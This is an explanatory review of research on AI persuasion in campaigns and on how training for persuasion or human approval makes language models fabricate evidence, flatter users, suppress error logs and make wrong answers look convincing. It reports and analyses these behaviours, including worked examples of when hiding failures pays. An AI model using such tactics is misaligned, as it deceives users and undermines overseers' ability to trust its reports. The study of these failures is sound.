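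The effects still faded a great deal. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, having talked to a canvasser or the AI had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

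These comparisons put the human persuaders at a disadvantage in some ways. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing until their partner had replied, and canvassers may do better in person. They were also talking to strangers, and a chatbot might not outperform a friend or a family doctor. But the researchers tested a situation close to that of American political campaigns, which send billions of text messages to strangers in each election cycle.

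### Does it help to know who the voter is?

Much of the worry about political persuasion by machines concerns personal data, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy associated with claims of individually targeted messages in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave this worry some support in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where they found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had personal information about the person it was debating.

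The larger study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that personal data had a much smaller effect. They gave the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons. They also trained models, and separately a reward model, on data that included facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a baseline effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

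Part of the disagreement may come from what each team compared. Salvi and colleagues compared a chatbot that had personal data with human opponents, but the chatbot could also have drawn on other strengths, such as speed. The larger study compared chatbots with and without personal data, which isolates the effect of the data. Salvi and colleagues also had far fewer participants, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

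There are also reasons to expect personalisation to have a small effect. It can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues think their results suggest that people mostly respond alike. People also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so giving a chatbot personal data beforehand may add little to what it can pick up as they type. Personal data would then be more useful for a leaflet than for a chatbot. Richer data, such as years of someone's private messages, might still help more, but neither team tested it.

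### What campaigns are doing with chatbots

Campaigns have started using chatbots to text voters. Convos, an American company that sells this service, launched in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year, according to KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). It aimed to work with more than 100 campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections, and by July it had reached about half that number. A person almost always writes the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies.

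CBS News reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, had sent over 3 million texts during the midterm campaign, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. The firm has trained its chatbots in deep canvassing, one of the strategies that did worse than a bare instruction in the 2025 experiments. Deep canvassing may still be a good choice, since a campaign also has to keep voters talking and wants to learn what they think. One woman talked to a chatbot for more than half an hour and then described coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone.

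The campaign can read such conversations, and most states do not require it to tell voters that they are texting with AI. The woman knew she was talking to a "digital assistant", but she may not have known who would read her story. Convos also scores each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Personal data may therefore help campaigns more in deciding whom to contact than what to say.

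Convos says its chatbots discuss only material the campaign has supplied, and Vector uses another chatbot to check each answer. These precautions should reduce the number of invented facts, but a campaign's speeches and press releases are not neutral sources.

Other candidates try to influence the chatbots that voters consult on their own. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps people run for office, built a system to track what chatbots tell voters about candidates, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). It found that chatbots' answers about an election for a Denver-area transport board seemed confused. One candidate responded by getting profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website. This was good for voters, but consultants are also advising candidates to appear on Reddit and Wikipedia because chatbots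 draw on those sites, and the same technique would work for getting chatbots to repeat misleading claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on how people used Grok in political discussions on X during Portugal's 2025 elections. They also cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with members of the public.

### Paid participants and real voters

Sceptics doubt that the experiments tell us much about elections. Participants volunteered for paid research and gave a chatbot several minutes of attention, which most voters would not do. Outside a survey, people can ignore a message, and they also hear from the other side. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in their 2025 paper that people may be least willing to have the long, fact-filled conversations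 that persuade best.

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, of which about 400 led to a conversation. So few conversations would limit the average effect on the people texted. If each conversation moved the voter by 4 points, as the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters, the average shift among everyone texted would be 4 × 400 / 23,000, or about 0.07 points. If a third of that lasted a month, about 0.02 points would remain. Even if each conversation moved the voter by 15.9 points, the estimate for the most persuasive possible chatbot, the initial average shift would be less than 0.3 points.

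This is a good argument against expecting AI texts to swing many elections by themselves. But texts are cheap, and Vector says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. The 2026 follow-up still found an effect months later, though only of about 2 points. The experimental effects are therefore unlikely to be just politeness towards researchers, since people have little reason to keep up a polite answer for that long. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

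The low reply rates also don't apply to chatbots that people choose to consult. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026). One voter in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, race by race, which is probably more attention than any campaign text would get.

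In the experiments, the researchers told the models what to argue for. ChatGPT told this voter that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views, and OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep their answers politically neutral. But a chatbot can influence voters without favouring a side. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select information that reinforces a user's existing leanings, so people become more confident without learning much.

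If the owner of a widely used chatbot wanted to favour a side, competition between campaigns would not cancel the effect. Two rival candidates who text voters with equally good chatbots may largely offset each other, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying both could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

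## What does a model learn when it is trained to persuade?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the reward model made chatbots more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts, without changing the chatbots themselves. Reinforcement learning does change the underlying model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used it to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one, and the small model's average results came close to those of some bigger models. But a reward for changing someone's mind does not favor true statements over false ones, so the model learns whatever tactics work. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues tracked which tactics models learned.

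### A prosecutor, a juror and a list of evidence

In an open debate, a model can bring in any fact, and researchers struggle to tell which ones it has made up. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1,221 games that other researchers had built from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, between 1674 and 1913. Each game has a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor, sees the list and argues for a conviction over three rounds. Another plays the juror, who can't see the list and gives a probability of guilt after each round. If the prosecutor mentions a witness or document that isn't on the list, the model has invented it.

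The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. A neutral juror began with a belief in guilt of 0.5. A stubborn juror began at 0.1 and had instructions to discount weak or vague arguments. The reward for a game was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and r_f is a score for writing in the correct format. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but honesty earned it nothing.

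They then had a language model audit the games against a list of persuasion strategies, 11 of which they call misaligned. Four of these distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive: threats, social punishment, discouragement, making the listener dependent, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules of the decision, and "belief coercion" (dictating the conclusion the juror should reach). Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

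The audit treats the other 31 strategies on the list as acceptable, although they include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and subtle cues that often work unconsciously. Many philosophers would call some of these manipulative, so the audit probably undercounts manipulation.

### From one invention per game to six

Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average, and Qwen3-8B shifted it by 0.37. After 100 steps of training, both models shifted it by 0.86. The juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.10, so its average final belief was about 0.96. Fabricated claims also rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter. The biggest increases were in false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion.

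One game concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained Qwen3-4B, as prosecutor, relied mostly on real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief in their guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.45, held back by the lack of an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In the second round, the prosecutor produced a handwritten note in which one of the defendants confessed. It also produced surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed.

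After training, Qwen3-4B made up evidence in 73% of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one, probably because the stubborn juror needed much stronger evidence. The juror had instructions to follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of guilt by how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. Raising the neutral juror's probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.96 takes evidence that is 24 times more likely under guilt, while raising the stubborn juror's from 0.10 to 0.96 takes evidence that is 216 times more likely. The first round of the theft case supplied a factor of about 7. Real evidence will often run out before it reaches 216, while a prosecutor can keep inventing evidence.

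Wei and colleagues also tested the models in two games they had not trained on, both from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller who knows whether a house has a garage or a quiet location tries to get a buyer to come to a viewing. In the other, a nutritionist who knows, for example, that exercise helps and herbal tea doesn't advises a patient who wants more energy. After courtroom training, both models fabricated substantially more in both games, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. The models had therefore learned something more general than how to win old criminal trials. The nutrition game is weak evidence for this because its 28 versions all use the same five facts, but the house game had 211 versions.

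### Why honest arguments did not win out

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played under various instructions and measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief. They first removed the average effects of the case, the model and the instructions, because some cases are easier to win and some instructions produce better arguments. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations with success. Honest tactics were also associated with success, including logical appeals and anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point.

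A model that can win honestly may still learn to cheat, because a single speech can contain both a sound inference and a forged note. If both raise the juror's belief, training reinforces both. The reward would favour honesty only if inventions made the juror less convinced, and these jurors had no way to check. The associations between tactics and success don't prove that each tactic caused the success, but they fit what happened in training, where the same three misaligned strategies grew the most.

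### Did the model know it was making things up?

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it and presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model fails to notice. To tell which it was, they collected invented claims from before, during and after training and asked the models whether each was true of the case. In one version of the test, they gave the model the background and the list of evidence. In the other, they replayed the trial up to the moment before the invention, then had the judge interrupt with the question, which the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

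Later fabrications were more blatant, in that any given version of the model caught more of them. But later versions of the model were worse at catching the same fabrications, and all versions did worse during a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is hallucination, and that training made models less able to notice it.

Answers to the questions asked during the trial are harder to interpret. A model that calls its own forged note genuine may have failed to notice the forgery, or it may be lying because training rewarded it for securing convictions. The instruction to be truthful doesn't rule out lying, since the prosecutor had also ignored its original instruction to be honest.

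Wei and colleagues also added a training signal that taught the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence. The prosecutor became almost perfect at this, yet it used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before, which suggests that failure to notice invented evidence is not the main problem. By their definition, much of the remaining fabrication would be deception, provided the model can use this ability while writing its speech.

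### Training a more honest prosecutor

The researchers also told the prosecutor in detail which strategies were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. They then trained the models to imitate 614 games in which the auditor had found nothing wrong. When the games came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively. But once the models were rewarded for changing the juror's belief, they quickly went back to misaligned strategies. In one case, the prosecutor listed the rules it would follow in its written reasoning, including a ban on false claims, and then gave a speech citing a letter that wasn't in the evidence.

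Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by more than half. In models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini, they had fallen by 72.1% and 60.5%. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor trained this way did not invent a confession, and the juror still reached a belief of 0.82 after two rounds and voted to convict.

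The penalty made the models less persuasive. With it, belief shift improved by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, or by 31.0% and 48.5% with the imitation stage. Without a penalty, the improvements had been about 76% and 132%, although the starting points differed somewhat. A company that sells persuasion would have to give up some persuasiveness to make its product more honest.

Penalties also reduced coercion more than distortion. The size of the penalty may partly explain this. An invented confession that raises the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.90 adds 0.45 to the reward, and the penalty subtracts only 0.3, leaving a net gain. And because the penalty counts kinds of strategy rather than individual claims, a second invention in the same game brings no further penalty.

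### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a less direct kind of training for persuasion. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the source. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

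The table shows the second method's results. The win rate is how often audiences chose the trained model's text over the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. "Unsupported figures" are numbers that don't appear in the source. El and Zou use them as their test for disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem measured | Share of texts before | Share of texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
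| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign speeches also became about 2 to 3 percentage points more common.

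El and Zou present these results as a trade of honesty for success. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. Some paired figures in the paper's summary come from different models or training methods. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation paired with it is Qwen's. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

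The sales results also suggest that the lies did little to win customers. Llama's pitches won about 6 percentage points more often than an even split, but only about three more pitches per thousand misrepresented the product. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. By contrast, nearly every Old Bailey game against the stubborn juror contained an invention. A juror who asks for decisive proof rewards a lie much more than a shopper comparing two blurbs does.

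### Would people fall for it?

Nearly all the listeners in these experiments were language models, and models respond to arguments differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models were asked whether each of several thousand replies would change the poster's view. Their agreement with the posters' own verdicts scored between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals than people did. An invented expert might therefore be more persuasive to a model juror than to a human juror.

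GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audiences, scored lowest. Models also agreed with one another much more than with people. So although Wei and colleagues found similar results when they replaced their juror with a DeepSeek model, this is weak evidence that a human juror would react the same way.

Models can also be easy to mislead. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o abandoned about half of its correct answers on a test of knowledge and reasoning after three rounds of misleading arguments, and its accuracy fell from 55.85% to 27.32%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade. But a listener who is harder to persuade would not necessarily make a prosecutor more honest, since the prosecutor made more things up when facing the stubborn juror than when facing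 the neutral one.

Whether the listener suspects a lie matters more. Wei and colleagues told their juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence it revealed was true, so a forged confession counted as much as a real one. A real jury would also hear from the defence, which would ask to see the confession.

Suppose that a piece of invented evidence raises a juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.90 if it goes undetected, and lowers it to 0.10 if the defence exposes it. Inventing evidence then raises the juror's belief on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 56%. If the defence exposes each invention 20% of the time, a single invention helps the prosecutor. With six, there is a 74% chance that at least one is exposed, so they would not help unless they were much more persuasive together than one alone. A prosecutor trained against such jurors would probably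 learn to invent less, and to choose inventions that are hard to check.

El and Zou also think real users might penalise fabrication, but their test on people couldn't show this because participants had no product to compare the descriptions with. The 38 participants saw pairs of descriptions for 49 products and only said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, which suggests that the gain in appeal carries over to people. Many people wouldn't check the claims anyway, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing when a chatbot's claims were false.

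Training against more varied listeners may also change what a model learns. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) used the same trials, but some of its simulated jurors departed from Bayes' rule in ways that people do. Prosecutors trained against this mix were more persuasive in new cases than those trained only against jurors who all followed Bayes' rule. In the examples the researchers examined, these prosecutors anticipated counterarguments and used weak evidence more carefully.

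El and Zou point out that people may leave their shopping to AI assistants, which would read descriptions written by sellers' models. A seller could then train its model against the same kind of buyer it will sell to, and any profit from fabrication would depend on whether the assistant checks claims before buying.

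## Why would a system trained on human approval mislead the people who judge it?

Wei and colleagues rewarded their prosecutor for changing a juror's mind, so inventing evidence was a direct way to earn the reward. Developers of ordinary assistants want good answers, but ratings only measure what people thought of the answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what people want, what they judge to be good and what training rewards. For example, a company might want a program that sorts all its invoices correctly, which experts with unlimited time could check. A rater with ten minutes tries two or three invoices and approves the program if they come out right. A reward model trained on many such verdicts learns what approved programs tend to look like, and so inherits the mistakes raters tend to make.

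The recorded verdict may not reflect the rater's own opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare pieces of text and then secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

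### How a rater's mistake enters the reward

Modern RLHF largely follows Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People usually answered within five seconds. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the total score R(σ) of each clip σ predicted the choice:

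P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = e^R(σ₁) / (e^R(σ₁) + e^R(σ₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^R(σ₁) gives the formula that developers use for chatbots, with one score r for each answer. The researchers chose the scores that minimised

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ ln P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁)]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picked the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they picked the second, the values are swapped, and if they called it a tie, both are ½.

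Suppose that many people compare answers A and B, and that a share p of them picks A. If the reward model is flexible enough, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p, which means that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

So an answer that wins votes by flattering people gets the same lead as one that wins just as many by being correct.

Careless mistakes by judges do little damage. Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong but sounds authoritative, and 90% of people who know the subject pick A. A reward model fitted to their choices would score A higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. If one in ten judgements is instead a coin toss, the share picking A falls to 86% and the gap to about 1.8 points, so A still scores higher. Christiano and colleagues assumed this rate of random error and corrected for it.

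Mistakes do more harm when they all favour the same answer. Suppose that 60% of raters don't know the subject, and that 80% of these pick the wrong answer because it sounds authoritative. Then p = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, the lead is −0.08, and the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Correcting for random choices doesn't change the sign, and collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the same 48%. The usual check on a reward model is how often it predicts the preferred answer, and this may not reveal the problem either. When Wu deliberately corrupted labels, this accuracy barely changed even after the corruption had halved the reward signal.

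Training can turn a modest bias into a strong one. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the weaker the penalty, the further the model moves towards responses the reward model scores highly. For example, a model might initially agree with a mistaken user 20% of the time, while the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction because 73% of raters preferred it. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 1/3, it agrees 83% of the time, even though only 73% of raters preferred agreement.

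*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that whether training makes a model more agreeable depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward across the original model's answers. To a first approximation, the model becomes more agreeable if answers that endorse the belief score higher on average. In computational experiments, such differences in score were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

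### When does it pay to hide a failure?

Consider an assistant that has failed at a task and can either admit it or hide it. Admitting the failure earns an approval of 0.3. Hiding it earns 0.9 if the rater doesn't notice and 0 if she does. If a share q of raters notices, hiding earns 0.9 × (1 − q) on average:

| Share of raters who notice | Average approval for hiding | Approval for admitting |
|---|---|---|
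| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 in 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 in 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

If one rater in five notices a concealed failure, hiding failures brings the assistant more than twice as much reward on average as admitting them. Honesty brings more reward only when more than two-thirds of raters notice, so raters who catch half of all concealed failures would still be training the assistant to conceal them.

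The threshold also depends on how raters score an honest admission. If they gave it 0.6 instead of 0.3, honesty would earn more approval than hiding the failure once more than a third of raters noticed the failure. Raters who punish an assistant for admitting failure therefore increase its incentive to hide failures. And q can fall during training, because failures that are harder to spot earn more approval and become more common.

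### A hand in front of the camera

The first well-known case comes from robotics work by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's post about that research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if the robot was grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

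DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a different failure. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model sometimes overestimated the value of situations nobody had rated. One game-playing agent exploited such an error by hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. A person watching could easily have corrected the error, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploitation. Continued feedback would not have exposed the robot hand, because evaluators would still have been watching through the same camera.

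### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may not see everything a system does, and the camera is a simple example of this general problem. An assistant that searches the web or runs software does much of its work out of sight. The booking assistant's user, for example, never saw the error messages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of RLHF to raters who see only part of what happened. In this model, the rater forms a belief about what she didn't see, and the probability that she prefers one record to another depends on how good she expects the events behind each one to have been.

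Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the rater expects, given what she saw. Her overestimation is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and her underestimation is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). If J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs for a given policy, then

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Developers want to maximise J, but ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with the one that is truly best, and define two ways to go wrong:

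- A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy, and it also looks better to them.
- A policy shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they would the best policy, but it is actually worse. The system has spent effort on making a good impression that it should have spent on the task.

The paper's main theorem is that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy isn't one that RLHF favours, then the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the equation, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

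The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that developers fit the reward as if raters had seen everything. It also assumes that raters don't know the policy they are judging. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, could work out its true average value even without watching. The record depends only on events, not on what the system says about them, so the theorem doesn't cover a chatbot that reports its own success, a case that seems more dangerous. The theorem also describes the best policy under the learned reward, and a real training run may never find that policy.

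In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs graphics software and the user reads a log of its work. If the installation fails, the log shows an error unless the assistant has added a command that suppresses errors. A log with no message could mean a hidden failure or no attempt.

Suppose the user values no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −5, and a hidden failure at −6 because she won't know that anything needs fixing. If she thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and a 90% chance of meaning no attempt was made, she values it at −0.6, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Training therefore favours suppressing errors unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Lang and colleagues simulated the example with a range of values, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

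Making raters more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If she suspects that no message means the assistant skipped the job, training favours the long log, a result called overjustification.

Knowing exactly what raters see and believe isn't always enough for developers either. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't learn how much the user would mind the suppression by comparing logs.

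### Flattery in the preference data

Even raters who see everything may prefer the wrong answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

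To see whether human ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. They estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

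Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on the hardest misconceptions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment tested their ability to recognise the truth rather than their enjoyment of flattery.

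Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts reduced two kinds, including one that had increased during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human approval can't be the only cause.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that it may not even be the main one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They sorted comparisons from three datasets by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

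| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, rewards agreement mostly where it is appropriate. On moral and interpersonal questions, Chatbot Arena rewards agreement mostly where it is inappropriate, perhaps because its voters are judging answers to their own questions. Even if a dataset rewards only warranted agreement, a model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded, and so agree when it shouldn't.

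Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models had reached at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on preferences. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, one of the largest late increases, during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can verify.

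This is good evidence that sycophancy can arise even when raters contribute little to it. But it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because all three models learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and none was optimised against a reward model that scored its new answers, the kind of training in which a small bias can grow most. The example answers could also have come from chatbots that earlier training on approval had made sycophantic, in which case human approval would still be an indirect cause.

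Language models increasingly do the grading too, and they can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges instructed to value qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judges were instructed to play these qualities down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

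### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model can win approval by agreeing with the person judging it, but only if that person already has an opinion. It could also win approval by passing off wrong answers as right, and Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. People judged the models' work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

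The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. All earned more for correct verdicts. The share of correct answers barely changed with training, but approval rose, and so did the share of wrong answers that people judged to be correct:

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
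|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The untrained reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics that the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained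 model's programs and still made more mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later tried to build on these experiments and found serious problems in the code. It cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the reading questions, and it never gave the reward model the passage at all. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so, persuasive writing was almost the only thing it could learn. The code also cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task.

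Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with a newer model that could reason before answering. They also gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When the newer model was used with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, which means that much of the gain came from restoring the text.

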